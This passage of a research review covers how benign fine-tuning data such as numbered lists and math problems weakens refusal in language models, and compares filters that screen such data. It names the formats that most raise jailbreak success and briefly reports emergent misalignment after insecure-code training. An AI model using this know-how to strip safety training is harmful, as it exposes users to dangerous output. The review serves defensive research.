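The researchers also ranked GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems. Training on 100 random GSM8K problems raised the ASR to 41.0%, far more than random examples from Alpaca or Dolly did. Gradient matching with two anchors ordered the problems correctly, as the highest-ranked 100 gave an ASR of 53.4% and the lowest-ranked 100 gave 19.4%.

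Representation matching ranked the problems in the wrong order. The attack success rate (ASR) was 18.3% for the 100 it ranked highest and 47.3% for the 100 it ranked lowest. A developer who used it to filter out the most dangerous problems would have removed safer ones instead.

He and colleagues say the method fails because hidden states do not track the changes that training makes to the weights, so they are a noisy guide to the outcome. But noise alone would tend to weaken a ranking rather than reverse it, so a gap of 29 points in the wrong direction looks more like a systematic error. Chance may still explain part of the gap, because the random selections from GSM8K varied by 17.5 points between runs and the paper gives no standard deviation for these two results. The researchers conclude that gradient matching is more dependable across datasets, though it takes much more computation.

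### Lists, bullet points and math

The researchers read the selected examples and found that all the top Alpaca examples from representation matching had answers in lists or bullet points, such as a list of five ways to motivate yourself. Gradient matching selected a more varied set. With the illegal-activities anchors, 45 of its 100 Alpaca examples asked for a list, and with the hate-speech anchors, 32 were math or unit-conversion questions. About half of the top examples from Dolly had answers that began as a list.

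To check whether these formats were responsible, the researchers selected Alpaca examples by format alone. They searched the instructions for phrases such as "Give a list of" or "Calculate" and drew 100 examples of each type. The ASR was 39.4% after fine-tuning on the list examples, 56.3% after fine-tuning on the math examples, and 13.0% after fine-tuning on random examples. Both format-based results are below the 71.0% from representation matching, so that method must have selected for something besides the type of question.

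The most informative test changed the format and kept almost everything else the same. The researchers rewrote the responses in 100 random Alpaca pairs as lists, sometimes just by putting "1." in front of an ordinary paragraph. The ASR rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. The paper describes this as a doubling, which fits the average harmfulness score, but the ASR more than quadrupled. Since the topics and information were the same, the rise must have come from the list format.

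The rewritten answers did more damage than the 100 examples whose instructions asked for lists, probably in part because many answers to such instructions are not numbered. The examples printed in the paper include a comma-separated list of words and a sentence naming five states. Starting the response with a numeral may matter more than giving a list. He et al. suggest a similar mechanism. Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, and these examples may teach the model to open with "1. The first step is" instead of an apology.

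Zhao, Li and colleagues chose the list format in advance, whereas He and colleagues started from harmful examples and arrived at the same format. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found further support in newer models using their own ranking method. For each model, point-by-point answers made up more than half of the 1,000 Alpaca examples ranked most dangerous, compared with about 28% on average.

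The effect of math examples is harder to explain by their format. Many of the selected math answers were very short, sometimes a single number, and *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* found that fine-tuning on random examples with answers under four tokens also severely weakened refusal. The resulting model tended to give harmful answers of only a word or two, which limits their practical use. However, short answers cannot explain the effect of GSM8K, whose solutions take several steps. The researchers caution that the damage from math examples varied considerably with the questions used.

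The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between the average harmful gradient and the gradients of different kinds of data. It was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and about −0.04 for random selections. All three are close to zero, but the differences are unlikely to be chance because the random selections varied by only about 0.003. Similarity did not predict the amount of damage, since random GSM8K problems were less similar to the harmful gradient than the list examples were but gave a slightly higher ASR.

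An average of this kind would reveal an effect that all the examples in a dataset share, which a ranking of individual examples would not. The researchers used these averages only to explain their results and did not test whether they could serve as a warning sign.

### The same examples in other models

A ranking would be more useful if a developer could compute it once, on a small open model, and apply it to others. The researchers therefore fine-tuned three more models on the Alpaca examples they had selected with Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives the ASRs, with the original model for comparison.

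| Fine-tuned model | Random | Representation matching | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.0% | 71.0% | 66.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 28.8% | 71.8% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Chat | 25.9% | 57.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 34.2% | 49.3% | 48.8% |

The selected examples did more damage than random ones in every model, but their advantage was smaller on models less similar to the one used to rank them. For representation matching, it fell from 58 points on the original model to 43 on its larger sibling, 31 on Llama 3 and 15 on Google's Gemma. The gap narrowed partly because the random examples did more damage to the other three models than to the original. The researchers also trained Gemma at a lower learning rate, so its result is not strictly comparable with the others.

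The results differed for Dolly, where the 100 examples from representation matching gave an ASR of 31.8% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model used to select them, and 63.1% on the 13-billion-parameter version. How much an example weakens refusal therefore depends partly on the model, so a ranking from one model is only a rough guide to another.

All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are only weak evidence about whether the same 100 examples would affect a current commercial model, whose developers may have trained it on such formats alongside refusals.

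### Why finding the worst examples does not make the rest safe

He and colleagues showed that 100 selected examples are enough to break refusal when the model trains on nothing else. They never trained a model on Alpaca or Dolly with the highest-ranked examples removed, so their experiments don't show that the rest of each dataset would be safe. Reddy and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the loss of safety is concentrated in an identifiable subset of the data, which is a stronger claim than the experiments support.

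Their own baseline suggests that the remaining examples can also do harm. Alpaca contains about 52,000 examples, so five random draws of 100 would include, on average, about one of the 100 highest-ranked examples in total. Yet the random draws raised the ASR from 0% to an average of 13.0%, so most of this damage must have come from examples outside the top 100. Random subsets also caused damage in the tests by Guo, Chen and colleagues.

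Training on the full Alpaca dataset gave an ASR of 34.6%, about half that of the selected examples. The other examples might dilute the effect of the worst ones, but the lower ASR might equally reflect the different training schedule, since the model saw the full dataset only once, in batches of 128. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to train on the full dataset with and without the top-ranked examples, under the same settings.

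The best evidence for a possible defense is that the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples gave an ASR of only 3.8%, compared with 13.0% for random data. However, keeping only these examples means discarding more than 99% of the dataset, which is very different from deleting the worst few percent.

For GSM8K, the researchers also tested the models on 500 math problems to check whether the safer examples were still useful. Accuracy was 18.4% before fine-tuning, 21.0% after training on random examples and 19.2% after training on the lowest-ranked ones. They describe the results as similar. The random examples added about 13 correct answers and the lowest-ranked ones about four, but the variation between runs was nearly as large as this difference. Because accuracy improved so little in either case, the test cannot show whether the filter kept the useful examples.

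Three other groups have since run the missing experiment, deleting the 20% of examples with the highest two-anchor scores and training on the rest. All three found that the ranking offered little protection at the scale of a real filter. Li and colleagues found that deleting these examples sometimes left a model more harmful than deleting 20% at random. In *DataShield*, the deletion reduced the ASR of Llama 3.1 after training on Alpaca data from 61.75% to only 52.00%, compared with 11.00% for the original model. Reddy and colleagues found that it changed GCG's success rate by less than three points in each of four models. All three groups used the method as a baseline for their own filters, so they had little incentive to tune it.

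## Screening by a direction inside the model: LARF and DataShield

Two of the three groups that got little protection from the two-anchor ranking had built their own filters, which both use hidden states. Li and colleagues published layer-aware representation filtering (LARF) in July 2025, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues published their filter in *DataShield* in June 2026. He, Xia and Henderson had found hidden states unreliable, because ranking math problems by them put the safer problems among the most dangerous. The newer filters take hidden states from a middle layer, where much of the control over refusal seems to lie. They also compare each example with both harmful answers and refusals, so its score reflects its position on a line from refusing to complying.

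### How LARF finds the layer and ranks the data

Li and colleagues located the layer by changing the model's weights and counting refusals. They used 110 harmless instructions that sound dangerous, such as requests about how to "kill time". A model is often close to refusing such requests, so a small change in its weights can tip the decision. For each layer from the 11th onward, the researchers multiplied the weights by 1 + α and then by 1 − α, with α set to 0.1 or 0.2. A layer's sensitivity is

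k = max over α of [refusals at (1 + α) − refusals at (1 − α)] ÷ α

In Llama 3, layer 13 was the most sensitive, with k = 370. This means that strengthening the layer instead of weakening it produced 37 more refusals out of 110 at α = 0.1, or 74 more at α = 0.2. Layer 13 was also the most sensitive in Llama 3.1, while in Qwen2.5 it was layer 18.

To rank the data, the researchers took 100 harmful requests from 20 categories and paired each one with a harmful answer and with a refusal. They ran both sets through the model and averaged the hidden states at the last token, which gave one reference vector for harmful answers (r_unsafe) and one for refusals (r_safe). The score of a training example z with hidden state r(z) is

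score(z) = cos(r(z), r_unsafe) − cos(r(z), r_safe)

This is the two-anchor score with hidden states instead of gradients. Leaving out the refusals made the ranking worse at both ends.

LARF distinguished the most dangerous examples in a dataset from the safest very well. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 answered 13.25% of the requests in DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests that fine-tuned models are especially likely to answer. That rate rose to 49.50% after training on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF ranked most dangerous and to 22.50% after training on 1,000 random examples, but fell to 0.25% after training on the 1,000 that LARF ranked safest. The increases were largest for requests to write harmful content, such as disinformation and phishing messages, while the rates for requests about physical harm and illegal activities did not change significantly.

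LARF helped much less when it was used as a developer would use it, to delete the worst examples before training on everything else. Li and colleagues sampled 10,000 examples each from datasets for coding, medical questions and math, deleted 2,000 either by rank or at random, and trained on the rest. The table gives the ASR on DirectHarm4, counting only responses that GPT-4o gave the worst score.

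| Model | Deletion | Coding | Medical | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Random | 28.00% | 29.25% | 18.75% |
| Llama 3 | LARF | 22.00% | 28.75% | 18.00% |
| Llama 3.1 | Random | 14.50% | 11.00% | 14.50% |
| Llama 3.1 | LARF | 10.25% | 10.25% | 14.50% |
| Qwen2.5 | Random | 37.50% | 25.75% | 26.25% |
| Qwen2.5 | LARF | 31.50% | 20.50% | 25.50% |

LARF lowered the ASR by four to six points in four of the nine cases. In the other five, including all three with math data, it lowered the ASR by less than one point or not at all. The researchers write that LARF lowered the ASR in every case, but it stayed the same for Llama 3.1 on math data. They acknowledge that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of safety and suggest combining it with safer training methods.

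### Recognizing harm and complying anyway

Zhang and colleagues first asked why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal. A fine-tuned model might answer a harmful request because it no longer recognizes the harm, or it might recognize the harm and answer anyway. To distinguish these possibilities in Llama 3, they computed two directions. The harm recognition direction is the average hidden state of 100 harmless prompts minus that of 100 harmful ones, taken at the last token of each prompt. To compute the compliance direction, they paired harmful requests with both a harmful answer and a refusal, then subtracted the average hidden state of the refusals from that of the answers.

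The researchers then measured harmful and harmless requests, each paired once with an answer and once with a refusal, along both directions. The recognition direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones regardless of the response, and the compliance direction separated answers from refusals regardless of the request. In the middle layers, the cosine similarity between the two directions was close to 0, which suggests that the model represents harm and compliance separately.

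Next, they ran the harmful requests in DirectHarm4 through Llama 3 before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. Fine-tuning moved the hidden states far towards compliance in the middle and late layers, but only slightly towards the harmless side along the recognition direction. To check whether this small shift meant that the model now mistook harmful requests for harmless ones, the researchers also plotted the hidden states in two dimensions. Harmful and harmless prompts still formed separate groups after fine-tuning.

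The result agrees with Guo, Chen and colleagues' finding that the refusal signal survives harmless fine-tuning but a stronger compliance signal outweighs it. However, the DataShield analysis covers one model and does not establish a cause, because the researchers did not cancel the shift towards compliance to see whether refusals returned. Separate groups in a plot show that the hidden states still contain information about harm, but the fine-tuned model may use that information less than before.

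### The compliance shift score

DataShield uses the compliance direction to rank training examples. At each layer, the researchers averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of a response, then over 100 harmful answers and 100 refusals, and took the difference v. They chose the layer where the two groups are easiest to tell apart along v:

CAS = B ÷ (B + W)

CAS stands for compliance-aware score, B is the spread between the two groups, and W is the spread within them. A layer with B = 9 and W = 1 scores 0.9, and one with B = 5 and W = 5 scores 0.5. The best layers were 14 for both Llama models and 19 for Qwen2.5, each one layer above LARF's choice. Since LARF uses the hidden state that leaves its chosen layer, the two filters may be reading almost the same point in the model.

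For each training prompt x, the method compares the response in the dataset, y′, with the response the model would have given, y. The compliance shift score is

CSS(x) = ⟨h(y′) − h(y), v̂⟩

where h is the average hidden state of a response and v̂ is the compliance direction scaled to length 1. The inner product with v̂ is called a projection, and it measures how far a hidden state lies along the direction. The model's own response matters because training moves the model from what it would have written towards what the dataset contains.

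Suppose, for example, that hidden states have only two numbers, and that harmful answers average (4, 5) and refusals (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v̂ is (0.6, 0.8). If the response in training example A has the hidden state (3, 2), its projection is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. If the model's own response has the hidden state (2, 1), its projection is 2.0, and the score is the difference, 1.4. The response in example B might have a larger projection, 4.0, but if the model's own response already has a projection of 3.7, the score is only 0.3 and training on B would change little.

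Generating the model's own response to every prompt takes a lot of computation, so the researchers replace h(y) with the hidden state of the prompt's last token. The table adds invented values for that token.

| Example | Training response | Model's own response | Exact score | Last token of prompt | Shortcut score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

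With the shortcut, B ranks above A. The shortcut preserves the order only if the last token of the prompt already reflects how the model will respond.

To justify the shortcut, Zhang and colleagues compared the average scores of several sets of responses with GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the responses were, and found a correlation above 0.9 in all three models. But the sets included both acceptances and refusals, and for Alpaca and Dolly they used stock phrases such as "Sure! Allow me to" instead of the real responses. The high correlation therefore mainly shows that the score distinguishes acceptances from refusals. In a real dataset nearly every response is an answer, so the filter must rank answers against one another. The paper reports no comparison of exact and shortcut scores for individual examples.

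### Deleting the highest-scoring fifth

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues sampled 10,000 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly, deleted the 20% of each sample with the highest scores and trained on the remaining 8,000. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses. The table gives the ASR on DirectHarm4, and the last column shows how much DataShield reduced the increase from fine-tuning. For example, Llama 3.1's ASR rose by 50.75 points after training on unfiltered Alpaca data, and DataShield prevented 29.25 of those points, or 58%.

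| Model | Data | Original model | No filter | LARF | DataShield | Increase prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 39.50% | 32.50% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 | Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 50.25% | 47.00% | 48% |
| Llama 3 | Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 15.00% | 14.25% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 62.50% | 60.00% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 | Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 34.75% | 26.75% | 67% |
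| Qwen2.5 | Dolly | 9.50% | 78.50% | 52.25% | 51.25% | 39% |

DataShield prevented more than half of the increase on Alpaca but less than half on Dolly. It beat LARF in every row, by 0.75 to 8 points, but the paper doesn't report variation between runs, so the smallest margins mean little. The test also doesn't compare DataShield with deleting a random 20% of the data, which can lower the ASR by itself. In July 2026, Wu, Qi and colleagues published a different filter, also called *DataShield*. In their tests on four other models, deleting a random 20% of Dolly lowered the ASR on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, by 3 to 13 points.

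Some of the figures in the June paper look like copying errors. The results for Qwen2.5 on unfiltered Dolly data match those for Llama 3 on Dolly data filtered with the two-anchor score, to two decimal places on all three test sets. The two models' Dolly results for another baseline, GradSafe, also match in this way. The 78.50% in the last row of the table and the 39% calculated from it are therefore unreliable. The HarmBench scores of the original Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models, 3.50% and 9.50%, are also the reverse of those in Li and colleagues' paper, so one of the papers may have swapped the labels. This matters less because the two models' scores on DirectHarm4 are close.

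Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise in compliance to "the cumulative effect of all training samples", which would explain why so much damage remains after the worst fifth of the samples is removed.

### Llama Guard and the other baselines

The researchers also ranked examples by the probability of being unsafe that Llama Guard 3 assigned to each one. This ranking is based on content, so comparing the other methods with it shows how much hidden states add. They trained models on the 1,000 highest-ranked and the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples from each method. The table gives the ASR on DirectHarm4.

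| Model | Data | Random 1,000 | Llama Guard, worst | Llama Guard, safest | DataShield, worst | DataShield, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Alpaca | 36.75% | 43.75% | 18.75% | 63.75% | 1.50% |
| Llama 3 | Dolly | 37.00% | 82.50% | 66.75% | 91.00% | 2.00% |
| Llama 3.1 | Alpaca | 26.25% | 40.25% | 18.75% | 47.00% | 0.75% |
| Llama 3.1 | Dolly | 21.50% | 40.75% | 55.25% | 84.75% | 3.25% |
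| Qwen2.5 | Alpaca | 26.25% | 44.25% | 27.50% | 45.50% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 | Dolly | 26.75% | 80.00% | 51.00% | 83.50% | 10.20% |

In Dolly, the examples that Llama Guard ranked worst did almost as much damage to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 as those that DataShield ranked worst. Some of Dolly's dangerous examples are visibly dubious, so a content classifier can find them. One example that DataShield ranked among the worst explains how to fake a fever to skip school. In Alpaca, Llama Guard's worst examples raised the ASR to only 40–44%. DataShield's raised it much more for Llama 3, but for Qwen2.5 the difference was about one point.

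Llama Guard was much worse at finding safe examples. The 1,000 Dolly examples it ranked safest did at least roughly twice as much damage as random ones in all three models. A developer who deleted data by this ranking would keep those examples. Among plainly harmless texts, small differences in Llama Guard's estimates probably have little to do with refusal. The paper does not test Llama Guard as a filter by deleting 20% of the data and training on the rest.

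GradSafe and SEAL are the other two baselines. GradSafe pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure", computes the gradient for some of the weights and compares that gradient with those of unsafe prompts. It ignores the response in the dataset, so it cannot detect a format that appears only in responses. On Alpaca, it ranked examples for Llama 3.1 backwards: the ASR was 9.00% for the examples it ranked least safe and 43.00% for those it ranked safest. Using GradSafe to delete 20% of the data lowered the ASR by only two to six points in the rows without apparent copying errors.

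SEAL trains a separate model to rank examples by how well they agree with a large safety dataset. The paper reports the same ASR on DirectHarm4 for SEAL's worst and safest 1,000 examples in all six combinations of model and dataset, which is almost certainly a mistake. Nearly all of these figures also appear in Li and colleagues' paper, where the two columns are also identical. So neither paper shows how well SEAL separates dangerous examples from safe ones. In the filtering test, SEAL's results fall between those of LARF and the two-anchor score in all six cases.

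In *DataShield*, Zhang and colleagues criticize LARF for the computation needed to find its layer, but in their own measurements LARF ranked 10,000 examples in 0.17 hours and DataShield took 0.50 hours. LARF's time may not include the search for its layer. The two-anchor score took 3.5 hours and SEAL took 40 hours.

### One direction or several

Wu and colleagues argue that a single average direction cannot capture everything that separates harmful answers from refusals, and that one model's ranking is a poor guide to another. Their filter takes hidden states from three layers in each of three models and finds the 16 main directions of harmful answers and the 16 main directions of refusals. If U contains one such set of directions, the share of a hidden state h that lies within them is

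φ(h, U) = ‖UUᵀh‖² ÷ ‖h‖²

The risk score is φ for harmful answers minus φ for refusals, averaged over the three models. When the researchers used this score to delete 20% of Dolly, the ASR of Qwen3-4B on HEx-PHI was 7.6%, compared with 19.3% for a simpler version based on average directions. The ASR was 5.5% versus 18.1% for Gemma 3 12B, and 19.1% versus 28.1% for Phi-3 medium. Developers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, but the gaps are wide enough to suggest that an average direction misses part of the signal.

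Their comparison found that different models rank data differently, which raises a practical problem for LARF and the June filter, because both rank data with the model that the developer will fine-tune. When two models each picked the riskiest 20% of examples, their sets had an average Jaccard overlap (the shared examples divided by all the examples in either set) of 0.51 on Alpaca and 0.42 on Dolly, so the models agreed on about 68% and 59% of the examples they flagged. At the same cutoff, the rank correlation between two models' risk scores was weak, averaging 0.08 on Alpaca and 0.22 on Dolly.

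Wu and colleagues also tested LARF on models that Li and colleagues had not used. When they computed LARF's ranking with the model they were fine-tuning, deleting 20% of Dolly lowered the ASR on HEx-PHI by 45% to 70% of its unfiltered value. For Phi-3 medium, it fell from 64.5% to 20.1%. These reductions are larger than LARF's in the June paper on the same dataset, although the models, judges and training settings differ. Wu and colleagues used LARF as a baseline to beat, so they had little reason to overstate its performance.

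The June filter needs access to the model's weights and hidden states, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A company that fine-tunes a model through a vendor's interface lacks this access, though the vendor could run the filter itself. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking the data with open models and reusing the filtered data, but all the models they protected were also open.

### Persona vectors and preference data

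Developers can use directions inside a model to screen for traits other than compliance. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as flattering the user or making up facts. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports that the projection of training data onto these vectors correlated strongly with how a model's behavior changed after training on that data. Zhang and colleagues cite persona vectors as one basis for their projection analysis.

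Xiao and Aranguri built a similar screen for preference data, in which each prompt has a better and a worse response. In OLMo 2, an open model from Ai2, they found that preference training made the model more likely to answer a harmful request when the user added a harmless formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". They computed a direction for this behavior from 150 prompts and ranked all 378,341 training pairs by how well the difference between the two responses matched it. They deleted the top 30,000 pairs and repeated the preference training from the same starting point. The share of harmful responses fell from 7.63% to 2.86%, compared with 6.67% after random deletion. Math and instruction-following scores did not change significantly.

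This is good causal evidence for screening by direction, but the cause was not harmless data. Many of the top-ranked pairs contained a harmful request, and the dataset marked complying as better than refusing. A language model that rated the toxicity of each response could also find such pairs. Deleting 30,000 pairs by its ratings gave 3.61%, and when only 3,000 pairs were deleted, its ratings worked better than the direction. The direction's main advantage was that ranking the dataset with it cost about $30, compared with $500 for the language model.

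### Whether the score would flag a harmless list

LARF would probably flag many harmless lists. For Llama 3.1, 872 of the 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF ranked most dangerous had point-by-point answers, compared with five of the 1,000 it ranked safest. Zhang and colleagues did not count lists, but the Dolly examples that their filter ranked worst were mostly long answers to open questions and brainstorming requests, while the safest were mostly short classifications or answers taken from a supplied passage. Of the three top-ranked examples they print, one is a numbered list and two are ordinary paragraphs.

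One possible reason is that refusals are usually short, while harmful answers are longer and often go step by step. The difference between their average hidden states includes everything that distinguishes them, so the compliance direction may partly measure length and format. This would explain why the top Alpaca examples for Llama 3.1 averaged 349 tokens, against 138 for the whole dataset. Researchers could test this by building the direction from short harmful answers and long refusals, but neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues did so.

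If the score depends partly on length, a dataset of short lists could score low. The answers in Zhao and colleagues' Structure dataset were short, but nobody has scored them with either filter. The June method could also miss a format that matters mostly at the start of a response, because it averages hidden states. Zhang and colleagues found that high-risk data changed the model's output on harmful requests most in the first few tokens, but their score averages over the whole training response.

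Even if the scores were high, deleting examples could not remove a format that the whole dataset shares. The dataset's average score might be a better warning. Zhang and colleagues calculated such averages to check their shortcut, but did not test whether a high average predicts damage.

Wu and colleagues also tried leaving the riskiest 20% of text segments out of the training loss instead of deleting whole examples. The model can then learn from the rest of each answer, but this method is better suited to a dangerous phrase than to a format that runs through the entire answer. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports a related weakness in experiments that used directions to detect undesirable traits planted in training data. Filtering individual tokens was less reliable for broad, diffuse traits than three other interventions that left the data in place.

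### What the filters do to useful data

Compliance with harmful requests is hard to separate from compliance with ordinary ones in this approach. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the compliance of responses, which they defined as following the user's instructions, formatting requirements and constraints. Developers who fine-tune a model usually want more of this. The researchers acknowledge that it is difficult to combine safety and usefulness in data for tasks that require long, multi-step answers, but they report no measure of the filtered models' usefulness.

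Li and colleagues found that after deleting 20% of the coding, medical and math data, the models' scores on matching tests stayed within 0.7 points of their scores after random deletion. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each fine-tuned model's responses to general instructions with the original model's. Deleting 20% of the data with LARF lowered the share of comparisons that the fine-tuned model won by about two points, and random deletion lowered it by about 1.7.

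These losses are small, but the tests do not isolate the kinds of answers that the filters remove most often. A company that wants its model to give long, point-by-point advice could lose many of its best examples to either filter, and a coding or math test would not reveal the loss. After training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples, the models often answered fewer harmful requests than the original models did, but neither the LARF paper nor the June filter's paper tested whether they also refused harmless requests.

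## Screening a million examples by their gradients: SafeTulu

LARF and DataShield rank examples by hidden states, which take much less compute than gradients. In DataShield's timings, ranking 10,000 examples with the two-anchor gradient score took hours, and a full fine-tuning dataset can contain nearly a million. In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues published SimpleLoRIF, a gradient method fast enough for a dataset of that size. They used it to delete a fifth of Tulu 3, a popular open dataset from Ai2, and called the rest SafeTulu. Small models trained on SafeTulu resisted GCG better than models trained on all of Tulu 3, but GCG still succeeded on 30% to 41% of harmful requests.

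### Compressing a gradient to 64 numbers

An example's gradient has one number for every weight in the model, so storing a million gradients in full is impractical. Most of the weights are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector by a matrix. A linear layer's gradient is a matrix of the same size, summed over the tokens of the text. Each token contributes the outer product of the layer's input at that token and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there.

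SimpleLoRIF shortens both vectors to 32 numbers before multiplying them, using the same random matrices for every example. The layer's gradient then has 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers, and the program never builds the full matrix. Random projection preserves inner products on average, so similar gradients tend to stay similar.

The next step is a rank-one factorization, which approximates the 32 × 32 matrix M as the product of two vectors, M ≈ uvᵀ, and reduces 1,024 numbers to 64. The approximation loses less than one might expect because a single example's gradient tends to lie mostly along a few directions. The technique comes from *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), which found that rank-one factors still gave useful estimates of which training examples had influenced a model's output.

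To compare a training example x with a harmful example t, the program works directly with the stored vectors:

s(x, t) = Σ over layers of (uₓ · uₜ) × (vₓ · vₜ)

This equals the inner product of the two rebuilt matrices. Suppose one example has u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1), and the other has u = (2, 1) and v = (1, 2). The first rebuilt matrix has the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), and the second has the rows (2, 4) and (1, 2). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 6 + 4 + 6 + 4 = 20. The shortcut gives (2 + 2) × (3 + 2) = 20 without building either matrix.

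### What the simplification leaves out

LoRIF also corrects its scores for curvature, which is how the gradient changes as the weights move. In practice, the correction gives less weight to directions in which many training examples have large gradients. SimpleLoRIF drops this correction and uses the plain inner product, as He and colleagues did. Reddy and colleagues argue that they only need to rank the examples, not estimate their influence accurately.

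However, the correction can also change the order of the examples. Li and colleagues tested LoRIF on the small model GPT-2 by measuring how well each method ranked models retrained on different subsets of the data. The rank correlation was 0.058 for plain inner products and 0.312 for a method that kept the correction and stored the same amount of data. On a seven-billion-parameter model, the gap was much smaller, 0.411 against 0.546, but the measure was different. SimpleLoRIF may therefore rank examples less well than it would with the correction, which its developers did not test on safety data.

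They also saved time by computing gradients for only the last four transformer blocks, the groups of layers that make up the model. Computing a gradient means running the text forward through every block and then working backwards from the output. The backward pass normally takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. SimpleLoRIF stops it after four blocks, which also reduces memory use and lets the program process more examples at once.

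The researchers used math questions to decide how many of the model's last blocks to take gradients from, and settled on four. They checked whether the questions that a model newly answered correctly after training had gradients close to those of its training examples. Gradients from four blocks predicted the newly correct answers moderately well, two blocks did noticeably worse, and six or eight added little. But learning to solve math problems is different from losing the habit of refusing, and LARF and DataShield both found the clearest signals about refusal in the middle layers. The middle layers feed into the last blocks, so the last blocks' gradients can reflect some of that signal, but they don't show how training would change the middle layers themselves.

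Compressing the gradients of all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3 took 1 hour and 1 minute on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, or about 32 examples per second on each GPU. This speed is partly due to computing the gradients with a very small model, Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion parameters. The DataShield timings came from larger models, so the two methods' speeds are not directly comparable.

### Testing the gradients on insecure code

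Before building the filter, Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could link harmful behavior to training data that looked unrelated to it. They used emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, while models fine-tuned on secure code did not.

The researchers took 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. They took a Qwen model and a Mistral model already fine-tuned on insecure code, asked them questions unrelated to programming, and kept the answers that a language model judged clearly harmful. They scored each code example by the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of those answers.

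They then measured how well the scores separated the two kinds of code, using the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. An AUC of 1.0 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance level, and a value below 0.5 means that the scores tend to rank secure examples above insecure ones.

| Model computing the gradients | Source of the harmful answers | AUC before fine-tuning on insecure code | AUC after |
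|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | Fine-tuned Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Fine-tuned Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Fine-tuned Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Fine-tuned Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

The abstract gives only the AUC of 0.865 for Mistral. With 12,000 examples, the 0.604 for Qwen is unlikely to be due to chance, but a filter based on those scores would work poorly. If the scores of both kinds of code were normally distributed with the same spread, deleting the top-scoring 20% of an even mixture would remove about 37% of the insecure examples and 3% of the secure ones at an AUC of 0.865. At 0.604, it would remove about 25% and 15%, compared with 20% of each if examples were deleted at random.

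Fine-tuning on insecure code raised Qwen's AUC by only 0.05, so most of the evidence for a link between the code and the harmful answers comes from one model. The gradients also transferred unreliably between models. Fine-tuned Mistral separated insecure from secure code almost as well with Qwen's harmful answers as with its own, but when fine-tuned Qwen used Mistral's answers, it scored the secure example higher than the insecure one about three times out of four.

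A developer filtering data before training has only the model before fine-tuning, and neither model's gradients separated the code well at that stage. The test therefore supports using gradients to trace harmful behavior to its source after training much more than it supports screening data in advance, which is how the researchers used the method on Tulu 3.

### Building SafeTulu

The reference set for SafeTulu was 43,469 unsafe responses, with their prompts, from SafeRLHF, a dataset of requests and answers with safety labels. The researchers grouped these examples into clusters with similar gradients and compared each Tulu 3 example's gradient with the average of its nearest cluster. With a single overall average, an example that closely resembled only one kind of harm might have scored low. They then deleted the 20% of Tulu 3 examples with the highest similarity, about 188,000.

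SafeTulu has no safe reference set, although He and colleagues needed one to rank their data correctly. Reddy and colleagues used thousands of times as many harmful examples and took gradients over whole documents instead of the first ten tokens of each response. They did not test whether either change made up for the missing reference set.

They fine-tuned three small models (Qwen 3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Olmo 2 1B), and later Llama 3.1 8B, three times each on every version of the data. To measure safety, they ran GCG for 500 steps on each harmful request in the JailbreakBench test suite and had a classifier judge the responses. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR). Each alternative filter also deleted 20% of Tulu 3.

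| Model | No filter | Random deletion | Language-model judge | Two-anchor score | SafeTulu | Fall from no filter to SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% | 10.7 points (22%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% | 7.7 points (20%) |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% | 7.0 points (14%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% | 4.7 points (40%) |

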